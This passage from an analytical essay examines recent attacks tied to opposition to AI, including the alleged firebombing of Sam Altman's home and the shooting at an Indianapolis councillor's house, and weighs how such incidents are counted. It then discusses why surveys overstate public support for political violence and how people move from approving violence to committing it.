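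His alleged motive is unusually well documented. Exame reports that he was carrying a text called *Your Last Warning*, which advocated killing AI companies' chief executives and investors, listed names and addresses, and presented the attack as proof of his commitment. In a CNN report, *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly*, Duffy writes that the document also discussed the danger AI poses to humanity, according to the FBI's complaint. Some months earlier, he had talked to the hosts of an AI podcast about "Luigi-ing tech CEOs", a reference to Luigi Mangione, whom prosecutors accuse of murdering Brian Thompson, the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, in December 2024.

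Moreno-Gama had also spent time in online forums about AI risk. In the weeks before the attack, he posted on PauseAI's Discord server, which anybody can join. PauseAI said he was not a formal member. Stop AI said he had asked on its forum whether talking about violence would get him banned, and that he stopped posting when its moderators said yes.

He faces state and federal prosecutions. California charged him with crimes including two counts of attempted murder, and he pleaded not guilty on 5 May, Rodriguez reported for the Associated Press. He has also pleaded not guilty to federal charges of attempted destruction of property by means of explosives and possession of an unregistered firearm, according to Courthouse News. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that on 8 July, after he asked for more time, a judge scheduled the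 preliminary hearing in the state case for 19 August. At that hearing, a judge decides whether the evidence justifies a trial.

The prosecution and defence mainly dispute his intentions and state of mind. His public defender, Diamond Ward, says he was in acute psychosis at the time. Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* quotes her as saying that prosecutors had turned "a vandalism case into an attempted murder, life exposure case" to please a billionaire. She also said that he is autistic and had begun seeing a psychiatrist in February. A prosecutor complained that the defence had blacked out most of a doctor's report. In June his lawyers were seeking mental-health diversion, in which a court orders treatment in place of prosecution. By July he had a qualifying diagnosis, but Ward said the defence was not pursuing diversion for the time being.

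Police also looked for a possible accomplice. According to records obtained by the San Francisco Chronicle and summarised in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026), an unidentified young woman rang the suspect's hotel on 8 April to request a late checkout for him. She could have been a friend or relative with no part in the attack.

If the prosecutors' account of his actions is right, the case passes all three tests, even if a jury accepted everything Ward has said. She disputes how serious the act was and how responsible he was for it, but she has not offered another reason why a young man from Texas would attack the home and the workplace of the same AI executive on one morning. Psychosis can also occur alongside a belief about AI, and it may change how strongly a person holds that belief without changing its subject.

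### The shots at Ron Gibson's home

At about 12:45 a.m. on 6 April 2026, somebody fired 13 shots at the front door of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis City-County Council member, while he and his eight-year-old son were asleep inside. Neither was injured. WFYI (2026), the city's public radio station, reported that the attacker left a note on the doorstep reading "No Data Centers".

Five days earlier, a city commission had approved a land-use change to allow a $500 million data centre in Gibson's district. Residents had objected to its likely effects on water, electricity and pollution, but Gibson had publicly supported the project. Axios' *City-County Councilor Ron Gibson stands by data center after shooting* (2026) reports that he still supported it after the attack, and describes the shooting as the first time that opposition to data centres in the county had turned violent. Protect Martindale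 Brightwood, the neighbourhood group campaigning against the project, condemned the shooting in a statement quoted by Mirror Indy (2026).

The Indianapolis police called it an "isolated, targeted incident", and the FBI joined the investigation. By late October nobody had been arrested, so the only evidence of motive is the note and the timing. Both suggest that the motive was the data centre dispute, but somebody with a private grudge could have used the dispute as cover and written the note to mislead.

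The case clearly passes the violence test and probably the target test. The motive test is harder to apply, because the note was about data centres and did not mention AI. Somebody who objects to a large building's noise and water use might object equally to a factory, and data centres also store ordinary business records and run websites. The third test counts anger at the buildings AI runs in as "a belief about AI", so the shooting qualifies. Under a narrower definition, covering only beliefs about the technology and its effects on people, its status would be unknown until an arrest or a confession revealed what the attacker thought.

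### Threats and a gunshot in San Francisco

On 21 November 2025 OpenAI told staff in San Francisco to stay inside their offices after the police received a report that a co-founder of Stop AI had threatened to harm people there and might have obtained weapons. No attack followed. Stop AI said he had renounced non-violence and had assaulted another member who refused to give him access to the group's money. Duffy reports that the group later said its co-founders had been removed after "provocative statements regarding violence".

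Considered as a threat, this incident would meet the target and motive tests but not the violence test. The alleged assault on the other member was violence, but it fails the other two tests because the reported quarrel was over money and the victim opposed AI. The report to the police was second-hand. Stop AI's members were worried enough to warn others, but their warning does not establish what he planned.

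Threats are far more common than attacks. The Soufan Center, which studies security threats, found hundreds of online posts containing threatening language, according to the Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge*, though these were only a small fraction of the discussion. A count that included every such post would mainly measure how people write online.

Two days after the fire at Altman's house, police arrested two people over a gunshot reportedly fired from a car near the same address. No evidence of an AI-related motive has become public. The timing and location alone do not establish a motive, so the incident belongs among the unexplained ones unless investigators find evidence that the shooter chose the house because of who lived there.

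### Killers with opinions about AI

Members of the Zizian group shared a fear of dangerous AI with the rationalist movement they had left, but they also held beliefs about animals, morality and the mind that few other people held. Prosecutors have linked people connected with the group to the deaths of a California landlord, a married couple in Pennsylvania and a US Border Patrol agent in Vermont. In 2025 federal prosecutors charged a young woman from the group with the agent's murder, and she pleaded not guilty. A man faces a murder charge in California over the landlord's death.

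None of these victims worked on AI or made decisions about it. The landlord had been in a dispute with members over rent, the couple were the parents of a member, and the agent had stopped a car. The killings therefore fail the target test, and no public evidence suggests a motive related to AI. The members' opinions about AI are not enough to make the killings attacks over AI, though the group's history is still relevant to how a small, isolated circle can become dangerous.

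The people who attacked a San Diego mosque in 2026 had complained about AI in a text that covered many themes. A person who hates both Muslims and AI companies and attacks a mosque has acted on hatred of Muslims. Treating the complaint about AI as the motive would give too much weight to one theme.

Extremist groups also take up the subject deliberately. Exame reports that members of white supremacist organisations in Michigan and Texas have combined opposition to data centres with antisemitic slogans on banners and stickers. An attack on a data centre by a member of such a group would be hard to classify, because it could express antisemitism as much as a view about AI. The check on the target would help only a little, since it would show whether the site's link with AI mattered to the attacker but not whether the attacker believed that link was part of a Jewish conspiracy.

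### Burned cars and broken cameras

In early 2025 people in several American states set fire to Tesla cars, dealerships and charging stations. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, was then leading the Trump administration's effort to cut the federal government, and most of the slogans and statements were about him and his politics. The US attorney general called the attacks domestic terrorism, and federal prosecutors charged several people. The arsons fail the target test because, although Tesla develops AI for self-driving cars, the attackers would probably have chosen it even if it had made only ordinary electric cars.

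Attacks on robotaxis are harder to classify. A crowd in San Francisco burned an empty Waymo car during Lunar New Year celebrations in February 2024, and people in Los Angeles burned several during protests over immigration raids in June 2025. The target's link with AI is obvious because AI drives the car, but the attackers' motive is seldom clear. Some people dislike the cameras on the cars, some fear for drivers' jobs, and others in a crowd destroy an empty vehicle because nobody is there to stop them. Any of them might also have burned an ordinary car.

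By early September 2026, people had destroyed more than 240 cameras made by Flock Safety, an American company whose cameras use AI to read number plates, according to Exame's account of McCabe's analysis for CSIS. The analysis treats this as vandalism, not terrorism. People who break these cameras usually object to the state tracking where people drive, and would probably object as strongly if clerks read the plates by hand. But clerks could never read millions of plates a day, so tracking on this scale depends on AI. The attacks pass the motive test if a complaint about surveillance that AI makes possible is a complaint about AI. There is no agreement on whether it is, and the choice affects the total number of attacks counted more than any other.

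### Kaczynski and the "mega-machine"

Ted Kaczynski, the American known as the Unabomber, killed three people and injured 23 between 1978 and 1996. His victims included computer scientists, an airline president, an advertising executive and a forestry lobbyist. In 1995 *The Washington Post* published his 35,000-word essay *Industrial Society and Its Future*, after he promised to stop killing if a newspaper printed it. His brother recognised the ideas and alerted the FBI. Kaczynski pleaded guilty in 1998 and died in prison in 2023.

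Ted Kaczynski argued that technology forms a single system that nobody controls, that it forces people to live in ways evolution did not prepare them for, and that reform is impossible because the useful parts depend on the harmful ones. He concluded that people had to bring down the whole system. He discussed AI in a few paragraphs. If machines came to make better decisions than people, he wrote, society would either let them decide everything or leave control with a small elite that no longer needed anybody else's work. In the first case, people would lose power without ever choosing to give it up, because they would come to depend on the machines so heavily that switching them off would amount to suicide.

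Ted Kaczynski's ideas were less original than his notoriety suggests. In 2021 the political theorist Sean Fleming traced them to the French philosopher Jacques Ellul, the zoologist Desmond Morris and the psychologist Martin Seligman. The historian Lewis Mumford had also described society as a huge machine made up of people, which he called the "megamachine", in the 1960s.

Mauro Lubrano, a lecturer in international relations at the University of Bath, defines anti-technology extremism in similar terms. In *A Silent Escalation* (2026), he writes that these extremists see technology as a "mega-machine" of interdependent parts in which people are only cogs. They want to eradicate it because they think it threatens people's livelihoods, their sense of what it is to be human, and their survival. Very different movements can adopt this idea. Insurrectionary anarchists see the machine as a form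 of domination, eco-extremists as the destroyer of wild nature, and eco-fascists as a cause of racial and cultural decline.

Lubrano says that for decades some attackers have damaged infrastructure, hoping that the technological system will fail without it, while others have attacked people who represent technology, mostly for the publicity. The most important part of that system changes as technology develops, and he thinks AI has recently become that part because it touches so many grievances and has come to symbolise the whole system. On this view the attack on Altman was another step in a quiet escalation over about fifteen years, and the press noticed it only because the target was famous.

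The claim of an escalation lacks good figures. Lubrano himself writes that nobody has compiled a comprehensive global database of anti-technology attacks, and that existing databases misclassify many of them, often listing even Kaczynski as an environmentalist. Without a consistent count, a rise in reported attacks may be a rise in attention. His evidence for the spring of 2026 is a list of incidents from four countries:

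| Incident | What the attackers or suspect allegedly did | Connection with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Berlin, January 2026 | The Vulkangruppe, a German left-wing group, cut electricity to tens of thousands of homes | One complaint among several |
| Rome, a few days before 6 April | An anarcho-primitivist planned attacks, under Kaczynski's influence | Not established |
| Bourges, France, on the night of the Gibson shooting | An anarchist cell cut power to arms factories | Not established |
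| Indianapolis and San Francisco, April 2026 | The attacks on Gibson, Altman and OpenAI | Central |

The Vulkangruppe, or "Volcano Group", had also cut the power to Tesla's factory near Berlin in March 2024. In its statement, the group accused the company of consuming land, water and workers, and AI was at most a side issue. After the January 2026 outage in Berlin, a letter in the group's name condemned the energy industry and, reportedly, the power use of AI data centres. Most of the people who lost heating and light had nothing to do with AI. The Tesla sabotage fails the target and motive tests. The Berlin outage might partly pass the motive test, but the attackers would probably have hit the energy supply even if AI did not exist.

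The Soufan Center (2025) gives a clearer example of an attack on a data centre that was not motivated by opposition to AI. In 2025, protesters in Nepal set fire to a data centre in Kathmandu and disrupted internet access across the country. They were protesting against corruption and unemployment, and the centre did not run AI. The Soufan Center suggests that data centres could become symbolic targets if people come to blame AI for job losses. That warning is reasonable, but it does not make the Kathmandu fire an act of violence over AI.

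### AI as the goal or as one grievance

In *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026), an article for the Global Network on Extremism and Technology (GNET), the extremism researcher Jordyn Abrams separates these cases more clearly. She argues that the final goal of some violent ideologies is entirely about technology, either to destroy the industrial system or to destroy only one kind of technology, such as AI. In others, hostility to technology is part of an existing movement with a different main goal.

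Separating attacks over AI from attacks by people with other causes helps predict what would satisfy an attacker. If governments banned AI development, a person whose goal was to end it would have no reason to attack, but a neo-Nazi who complained about data centres would still have his other motives. The distinction also affects counts, because a count of every attack by someone with a grievance about technology would include much violence that would have happened without that grievance.

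| | AI or technology is the goal | AI is one grievance among others |
|---|---|---|
| Known attackers | Kaczynski (technology as a whole); Moreno-Gama, if the allegations are true (AI) | The Vulkangruppe; the San Diego mosque attackers |
| Would probably attack something else if AI disappeared | Kaczynski yes, Moreno-Gama not necessarily | Yes |

Abrams calls Kaczynski the ideological forefather of modern anti-technology extremism, and Lubrano treats the attack on Altman as part of the same history. But Moreno-Gama seems to have little in common with that tradition. People who fear extinction from AI usually want other technologies to continue, and many of them work in computing. His alleged document concerned AI's threat to humanity rather than the evils of industrial life. His reported model was Mangione, whose case concerned health insurance, but an attacker can copy another's method of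 getting attention without sharing his cause.

The Gibson shooting may fit neither of Abrams's categories. The shooter may have had no ideology, only a strong objection to one building. The Counter Extremism Project, a non-profit organisation, says that counterterrorism agencies mostly look for organisations, money and allegiance to a known doctrine. An angry local resident or a worker who blames automation for losing a job would show none of these. The organisation also warns that two incidents do not establish a movement.

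### The CSIS count of two

The McCabe analysis of October 2026 is the most careful count so far of anti-AI attacks in the United States. According to Exame, it defines terrorism as violence by people outside government who intend to kill and to advance a political aim by intimidating or coercing a wider public. Only two attacks met this definition, one on Gibson and one on Altman and OpenAI. The second includes both the fire at Altman's house and the break-in at OpenAI. Counting them separately would raise the total to three, although the danger would be the same.

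Both classifications depend on an inference about intent. Nobody knows what the person in Indianapolis wanted, but firing 13 times at the door of an occupied house is strong evidence of at least indifference to whether someone died. In San Francisco, the alleged statements to the guards and the document are evidence of intent to kill, which the defence disputes. If a jury acquitted Moreno-Gama of attempted murder because it doubted that he meant to kill anyone, CSIS might have to reconsider whether his attack met its definition.

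Two cases are very weak evidence of a trend, and CSIS has been criticised before for inferring one from a few cases. Its *Left-Wing Terrorism and Political Violence in the United States* drew on a dataset of 750 US terrorist attacks and plots between January 1994 and July 2025, and concluded from the first half of 2025 that left-wing attacks were rising. The extremism researcher Amy Cooter told LAist, a public radio station in Los Angeles, that the five cases behind that conclusion were too few to show a major increase. CSIS's analysis of AI attacks is more modest and does not claim that a wave has begun.

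Two attacks in a year reveal little about the underlying rate. If attacks happen independently of one another at a steady average rate, two in a year would be consistent with a true average anywhere from one every four years to about seven a year. Even if the average stayed at exactly two, about one year in seven would have no attacks and one in nineteen would have five or more. Neither a 2027 without attacks nor a year with four would therefore prove that the danger had changed. For comparison, the 750 attacks and plots in the CSIS data, which cover all causes, average about 24 a year.

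The independence assumption may be wrong, because the two attacks were only four days apart. If each had fallen on a random day of the year, the chance of their being so close would be about 2%. Moreno-Gama may well have heard about the Gibson shooting in Indianapolis before he acted, but it can hardly have given him the idea. According to the records that Maxwell summarises, he had been discussing attacks on executives for months, and he checked into his San Francisco hotel on 6 April, the day the shooting became public. The CSIS analysis likewise found no sign that the attackers influenced each other. A shared cause is more plausible, since organised opposition to data centres had grown quickly in the first quarter of 2026. Coincidence is also possible, because people notice clusters after the event without considering how many other patterns would have seemed as striking.

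### How earlier causes began

The analysis compares these two cases with the beginnings of other violent causes, including the African National Congress (ANC) campaign against apartheid in South Africa. The ANC's leaders had long relied on peaceful protest. In March 1960 the police shot dead 69 people at a demonstration in Sharpeville, and the government then banned the ANC. Some of its members concluded that peaceful politics had become impossible, and in 1961 they formed an armed wing that sabotaged government buildings and infrastructure.

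According to Exame, McCabe thinks the decisive question is whether some Americans who fear AI come to see violence as an acceptable response, rather than how many fear it. The South African case illustrates one thing that could lead them there, a belief that votes and protests cannot stop the technology. But Black South Africans had no vote in national elections, while American opponents of data centres vote, win and have delayed or cancelled projects worth billions of dollars. People who want to stop the most advanced AI have achieved less, and an international race gives them more reason to think local victories are irrelevant. The comparison therefore gives more reason for concern about people trying to stop advanced AI than about most opponents of data centres, even though one of the two attacks was apparently about a data centre.

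Small groups can also push members towards violence when the group's approval depends on it. Isolated attacks become more dangerous if later attackers copy their methods and targets. The analysis lists signs that would change its assessment: coordination between attackers, repeated methods or targets, open support for violence in extremist communities, and a wider belief that ordinary politics has failed.

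On the other side, it cites the movement against nuclear weapons and nuclear power, which stayed mostly peaceful apart from some property damage, and the Luddites in nineteenth-century England, who mainly destroyed machines. Political parties and civic organisations have also taken up AI in older arguments about jobs, privacy and corporate power, which gives opponents somewhere to take their complaints.

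The CSIS definition requires an intention to kill, so it would have missed most of the early violence by the ANC's armed wing in 1961 and by the Luddites in 1811. The ANC's wing at first mostly attacked buildings and tried to avoid killing people, and Luddite machine-breakers usually did not intend to kill anyone. In the AI dispute, a count limited to intended killings could likewise stay at two while sabotage spread. The broken cameras therefore need watching, even if most of the people who broke them were not thinking about AI. However, plenty of property damage never leads to anything worse.

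### How the total depends on the rule

The table shows how many incidents in the United States up to October 2026 count under different rules.

| Rule | Incidents that count | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on AI developers, in order to stop AI | Altman and OpenAI | 1 |
| CSIS definition of terrorism | The above and Gibson | 2 |
| Physical force, with an AI target and an AI motive | The same two, and any robotaxi or camera damage with a proven AI motive | 2, plus an unknown number |
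| The same, with serious threats included | The November 2025 threat at OpenAI as well | At least 3 |
| Any deliberate damage to equipment that uses AI | All broken Flock cameras and burned robotaxis as well | More than 240 |

Nearly all of the known total in the last row comes from a single kind of camera. The total is also the number of cameras broken, not the number of attacks, and one person may have broken several in a night, so adding it to a count of attacks mixes two units.

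No one died in any of the incidents that pass the three tests. Counting all violence by people with strong views about AI would add at least four deaths linked to the Zizians and the deaths at the San Diego mosque. This would make the AI dispute look deadly even though these victims had no part in it.

The strictest rule can also mislead. Counting only attacks intended to stop AI itself would leave out a campaign of violence against councillors who approved data centres, although such a campaign would affect who dared to support data centres. The three tests give a better total for judging whether the dispute over AI produces violence, provided that the unclear cases are shown alongside the clear ones. A company deciding how to protect its cars or cameras has less reason to care about the attackers' motives and could reasonably use the broadest rule.

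Further evidence could change even small totals. An arrest in Indianapolis might show that the attacker feared AI, was a neighbour worried about water, or had a private grudge and used the note to hide it. If the motive was a private grudge, the CSIS total would fall from two to one.

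## Approval of violence and the step to committing it

Robert Pape, who directs the Chicago Project on Security and Threats at the University of Chicago, says that "tens of millions of Americans support political violence", according to PolitiFact's *Are Democrats growing more accepting of political violence?* The CSIS data contain about 24 terrorist attacks and plots a year in the United States across all causes. If both figures are right, almost nobody who approves of violence ever commits any. Pape's figure may also include many people who do not approve of violence, because surveys count careless and misread answers as support.

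### Random answers

Online survey panels usually pay their members, and some members click through a questionnaire without reading it. Suppose 1% of people truly approve of political violence, and 10% of respondents answer a yes-or-no question at random. In a survey of 1,000 people, 100 answer at random and about 50 of them pick "yes". Of the 900 who read the question, 9 say "yes". The survey therefore records about 59 "yes" answers, or 5.9%, of which about 50 were random.

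Random answers distort rare opinions much more than common ones. With the same 10% of careless respondents, the results would be:

| True approval | Approval in the survey |
|---|---|
| 1% | 5.9% |
| 5% | 9.5% |
| 20% | 23% |
| 50% | 50% |

This error therefore has little effect on polls about whether the government should regulate AI, but it can make polls about whether it is acceptable to kill an opponent almost entirely wrong. Careless answers can also create a false trend. If the share of careless respondents fell from 10% to 5% between two surveys, measured approval would drop from 5.9% to about 3.5% even if nobody changed their mind.

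In *Current research overstates American support for political violence* (2022), Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer, Matthew Tyler and colleagues measured how much earlier surveys had overestimated that support. In four survey experiments with 4,904 people, they described specific acts of political violence and checked whether respondents had taken in what they read. Their median estimate of support for partisan violence was 2.9%, compared with a median of 18.5% across earlier estimates. Even on generous assumptions about the inattentive respondents, support was at most about 7%. Nearly everyone wanted the police to charge the attackers. A later report by Westwood's research group, the Polarization Research Lab, *Americans reject political violence, but see it as an imminent threat* (2025), puts support for acts such as partisan murder below 1%.

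Nathan Kalmoe and Lilliana Mason, whose earlier surveys had produced some of the higher figures, replied that support for violence is conditional. In their research, more people accepted violence when they imagined that the other party had used it first. A question about a single crime in calm circumstances would miss these people. The objection is reasonable, but people's answers about an imagined emergency are also a poor guide to what they would do in a real one. The other common reply is that even a small percentage of a large country is a lot of people. One per cent of American adults is more than 2.5 million.

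### What respondents think they are approving

Some respondents read a survey question about political violence carefully but understand it differently from the researchers. In PRRI's *Political Violence in America* (2026), 20% of Americans agreed that patriots "may have to resort to violence" to save the country, and 77% disagreed. A person could agree because they want violence or because they are pessimistic and expect it. *Why most polls overstate support for political violence* (Morris, 2025) criticises a similar Marist College question for the same ambiguity. Agreement with that question rose from 20% to 30% in 18 months, and commentators described those who agreed as seeing no alternative to violence, although the pollsters had not asked about alternatives.

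In *Support for Violence in the U.S*, the political scientist Ryan Kennedy describes putting two of the Chicago project's questions to 520 Americans on 12 September 2025 and having an AI interviewer ask them to explain their answers. Many had taken "force" to mean legal pressure, soldiers acting as police, or past struggles abroad. Ohio State University's *Do Americans really support political violence?* quotes his conclusion that real support "drops dramatically" once people clarify their answers.

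His results are preliminary, and the interview may have changed some opinions as well as clarifying them, because few people like defending violence to an interviewer, even an AI. He also ran the survey two days after a gunman murdered the conservative activist Charlie Kirk, when respondents may have been unusually reluctant to express approval of violence. It would be useful to repeat the interviews when there has been no recent political killing.

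Estimates of support for violence also depend on the number of questions asked. In *Party affiliation, political ideology, views on democracy and society*, Pear analysed a 2022 survey in which 8,620 adults said whether violence was justified for each of 17 political aims. Between 35% and 50% of Republicans, and about a quarter of Democrats, thought violence usually or always justified for at least one aim. A single careless answer among the 17 is enough to put a respondent in this group. Pear acknowledges that the party difference depends on which aims were listed.

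The same people answered very differently when asked what they would do themselves. Fewer than 3% were very or completely willing to threaten, injure or kill someone for a political purpose, with no significant difference between the parties. Fewer than 2% thought it very or extremely likely that they would shoot someone, even in a situation where they considered political violence justified.

### The newest American figures

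UC Davis researchers have repeated that survey every year since 2022, and it is probably the best series for following changes because they go back to many of the same people. They ask about damage to property, threats, injury and killing, with possible victims ranging from neighbours to national leaders, according to the UC Davis Centers for Violence Prevention's *Political Violence*.

Americans' support for political violence was high in 2022 and fell in 2023. *Trends in views of democracy and society and support for political violence* reports little or no change in 2024, although it was an election year. Support again stayed roughly stable between mid-2024 and mid-2025, according to UC Davis Health's *Survey shows little shift in Americans’ views on political violence* (2026).

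Support for political violence then fell. *Good News on Political Violence* (Kleinfeld, 2026) reports that researchers re-surveyed more than 7,500 people and found lower support on 51 of 53 measures in mid-2026. Willingness to do physical harm also fell across the political spectrum, according to *Support for political violence drops across the board* (Dolan, 2026). The results come from a preprint that has not yet been peer reviewed.

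The individual changes were small. Agreement that Americans may need force to save their way of life fell by 0.053 (95% confidence interval 0.030 to 0.077), according to the preprint's results quoted in *Study Finds Support for Political Violence Declining* (Knighton, 2026). Agreement that a civil war is coming within a few years rose by 0.044, while the belief that the country needs one hardly changed. Knighton, who writes for a gun-rights website, points out that people can expect a civil war without wanting one. Supporters of Trump's MAGA movement agreed more strongly than a year earlier that conditions might call for violence, while strong Democrats agreed less.

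Careless answers could explain part of the fall, but only if respondents had become more attentive within a year. People who keep answering a long annual survey may also differ from those who dropped out. Kleinfeld cites a separate measure that also fell. Threats and harassment against local officials rose sharply around Kirk's murder, then dropped to the lowest level since Princeton's Bridging Divides Initiative began counting them.

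### The person doing the most harm

People who reject political violence in general may accept it against somebody they fear. Scott Clifford, Lucia Lopez and Lucas Lothamer tested this in a study described in Good Authority's *Here's new evidence on American support for political violence* (2026). In February 2024, they asked Americans which person was causing the most harm to the country. About 46% named Joe Biden and 46% named Donald Trump. Respondents then said how far they supported or opposed ten acts against the person they had named, from cursing in their face to killing them.

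Few people supported the worst acts. More supported punching a politician, revealing where they were, or cursing at them. Only about 30% gave the most strongly opposed answer for all ten acts, but this doesn't mean that the other 70% favour violence, because they include anyone who felt neutral about cursing at a politician. In *Very few Americans support actual political violence*, Zilinsky reports nearly 20% support for sharing a targeted politician's location, but very little for lethal violence.

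In a follow-up experiment, each respondent considered an ordinary member of the other party, an unnamed leader of that party, or the person they had called most harmful. Support for aggression was clearly highest in the last case. Inattentive respondents inflated these results too, though less than on some older measures.

When nine in ten people in a survey about political violence name one of two presidents, their answers are almost no guide to how they feel about the head of an AI company or a councillor who supports a data centre. A pollster could adapt the design by asking people who they think is doing the most harm through AI. If the general pattern held, more people would approve of some aggression against a named executive than of "violence to stop AI".

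### Fear of technology and support for violence

A 2026 study in the journal *Terrorism and Political Violence* links fear of technology to support for violence. The link could arise because fear makes people more accepting of violence, because people who already like the idea of violence look for a threat to justify it, or because distrust of government produces both attitudes.

Careless survey respondents can make fear of technology and approval of violence look linked when they are not. Suppose 900 of 1,000 respondents answer carefully. Of these, 10% are very afraid of technology, and 1% approve of violence whether they are afraid or not. The other 100 answer both questions at random.

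| | Very afraid | Not very afraid |
|---|---|---|
| Careful respondents | 90 | 810 |
| Careful respondents who approve | 0.9 | 8.1 |
| Random respondents | 50 | 50 |
| Random respondents who approve | 25 | 25 |
| Approval in the survey | 18.5% | 3.8% |

Careless respondents who answer at random can make frightened people seem almost five times as likely to approve of violence, even when fear has no effect. This happens when few careful respondents are afraid, because random answers then make up a large share of the answers from people who say they are afraid. If half of the careful respondents were afraid, the false link would vanish. Researchers who define fear as an extreme score therefore need to remove careless respondents before interpreting such a link. Westwood and colleagues found that disengaged respondents had inflated the links between support for violence and its supposed causes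 about fourfold.

Earlier research on 5G supports the idea that anger connects the two. After people in Britain set fire to mobile phone masts in 2020, believing that 5G signals spread COVID-19, the psychologists Daniel Jolley and Jenny Paterson surveyed 601 British people. Those who believed the theory more strongly were angrier, and angrier people were more likely to call the attacks justified. This survey was also done at a single time, so it can't show whether the belief, the anger or the approval came first.

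Experiments can establish the direction of cause because they assign treatments at random. *Exposure to indirect terrorism and support for violence*, by Mukherjee, Ben Israel and Canetti, describes an experiment with 900 Israeli Jewish respondents that tested whether exposure to cyberterrorism makes people more supportive of violence against their own politicians. Researchers could similarly assign people at random to read a frightening or a reassuring account of AI. The experiment would only measure opinions minutes after reading, and its result might not apply in other countries. Hruschka found that risk and protective factors differ between countries, using data from 59,758 adults in 53 countries (*Risk and Protective Factors Vary Across Countries*).

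### Why attacks can rise while approval falls

The mid-2026 fall in support came a few months after the attacks on Altman and Gibson. Support can fall while attacks rise because far fewer people commit political violence than approve of it. For example, if the number of Americans who approve of it fell from 4 million to 3 million while the number who commit it rose from 20 to 25, only one approver in 120,000 would have acted.

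An actual killing may also reduce public approval of violence while giving a few people an example to copy. Brookings' *What the No Kings Day protest reveals about support for political violence* found that support for political violence had been growing among people at anti-Trump protests until the October 2025 round, the month after Kirk's murder. People may find violence easier to endorse as an idea than after watching a man die. But someone who already intends to attack could learn from the same news that one person with a gun can get the whole country's attention.

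The causes can also differ. Approval of violence between the parties may fall while anger over AI grows, and general surveys would mainly record the fall. With only two attacks, however, it is uncertain whether AI-related violence is rising.

### From opinion to action

Radicalisation can mean coming to accept violence for a cause or coming to commit it. McCauley and Moskalenko separate these meanings with two pyramids, listed here from bottom to top. The opinion pyramid consists of people who are indifferent to the cause, people who sympathise with it, people who think violence for it is justified, and people who feel a personal duty to take part in that violence. The action pyramid consists of inactive people, lawful activists, people who act illegally for the cause, and terrorists.

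A survey respondent who says violence is justified is at the third level of opinion but may be at the bottom level of action. Few surveys ask whether respondents feel a personal duty to act, which is probably more relevant to whether they commit violence. Many people think it is right for someone to fight in a war but never consider enlisting themselves.

The psychologist Fathali Moghaddam proposed a different model in 2005, a staircase that narrows as it rises. People on the ground floor feel unfairly treated. Those who see no fair way to improve their position climb higher. They direct their anger at an enemy, come to regard violence as moral and join a secret organisation, and a very few carry out an attack. The model explains why perceptions of justice matter, but it describes members of organisations better than lone attackers, who may skip most of the floors.

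A personal crisis can move someone from approving of violence to committing it. McCauley and Moskalenko use the term "unfreezing" for the loss of a job, a relationship or a home that leaves a person with fewer obligations and more need for new ones. *Life events and change in support for political violence*, a UC Davis study, reports that support rose for 14.2% of respondents and fell for 19.9% between 2022 and 2023, and that few life events were associated with any change. One exception was "I gave up on politics", which was associated with increased support. A crisis may still lead a few people who already approve of violence to commit it without raising average approval, and a survey could not detect this.

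Members of a *small group* can come to rely on its judgement instead of everybody else's. In 2005 the legal scholar Cass Sunstein and two colleagues brought about 60 people in Colorado together to discuss climate policy and other contested subjects with people of similar politics. After a short discussion, the liberal groups had become more liberal and the conservative groups more conservative, and members agreed with one another more. People in such groups hear mostly arguments for their own side and want to be good members. The participants went home afterwards, whereas members of an isolated circle have nobody outside it to disagree with them. A member of such a circle who is not persuaded by argument may still join an attack to avoid abandoning a friend.

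Online approval gives a lone person some of what a group provides. After the attack on Altman's house, The Soufan Center's *Violent Threats and Data Center Resistance Accelerate* (2026) found a limited but notable number of supportive messages, far fewer than after the killing of Brian Thompson. Approval of that killing was unusually open. In an Emerson College poll the week after Thompson's death, 41% of voters aged 18 to 29 called it acceptable, although young people in an ordinary national poll are a small subgroup and especially prone to careless answers. In April 2026 a warehouse worker in California allegedly compared himself to Thompson's killer after setting fire to his workplace in a dispute about pay, and said many people would understand.

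*Do Americans support political violence?*, from the UC Davis Centers for Violence Prevention, reports that heavy users of social media approve of violence more often than others. The Network Contagion Research Institute found the same association in a less reliable survey that did not use a random sample. That survey also found higher approval among women, according to Fox News' *'Assassination culture' is on the rise, especially among women, study warns*, but the suspects in the attacks that prompted the article were all men. If the finding is right, the people who approve most and the people who attack are largely different, and those who approve online would matter mainly as an audience.

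Paul Gill, John Horgan and Paige Deckert's 2014 study of 119 lone-actor terrorists in the United States and Europe found that about 64% had told family or friends that they intended to take part in terrorism. Friends and forum members may therefore be more useful than opinion polls for identifying a planned attack.

### Veilleux-Lepage's account of AI grievances

Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, a political scientist at the Royal Military College of Canada, argued in April 2026 that AI could produce violence by changing society, whether or not attackers use it. He groups the resulting grievances into three domains:

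1. *Economic order.* Workers lose jobs and the standing that their skills gave them, a few companies collect the profits, and towns near data centres pay in water, noise and electricity.
2. *State and institutional power.* Governments fail to regulate AI and also use it for surveillance, policing and war. He places fear of extinction here as well, because people who hold it believe that institutions are too slow to prevent a disaster.
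3. *Social and personal life.* AI weakens communities and people's sense of who they are, and sometimes harms someone directly. One example is a 14-year-old boy who killed himself in 2024 after long conversations with a companion chatbot.

Veilleux-Lepage connects the domains through an *accountability gap*. If a program rejects a disabled man's claim for benefits, he suffers a serious harm but can find nobody who chose to inflict it. The official he deals with did not make the decision, the engineers who wrote the program never heard of him, and the minister approved only the budget. Veilleux-Lepage expects people in this position to blame whoever or whatever is visible, such as a chief executive, a local councillor or a data centre. He adds that AI spreads faster than courts, unions and legislatures can respond, so more people conclude that complaining is useless. He also expects attackers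 to turn to easier targets as executives improve their security. The Soufan Center found that some of the most threatening language already concerned local decisions on data centres.

He presents this as a theoretical framework and does not test it against a dataset. He also warns governments that treating opposition to AI as extremism could persuade more people that lawful protest is closed to them.

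### What else an attack needs

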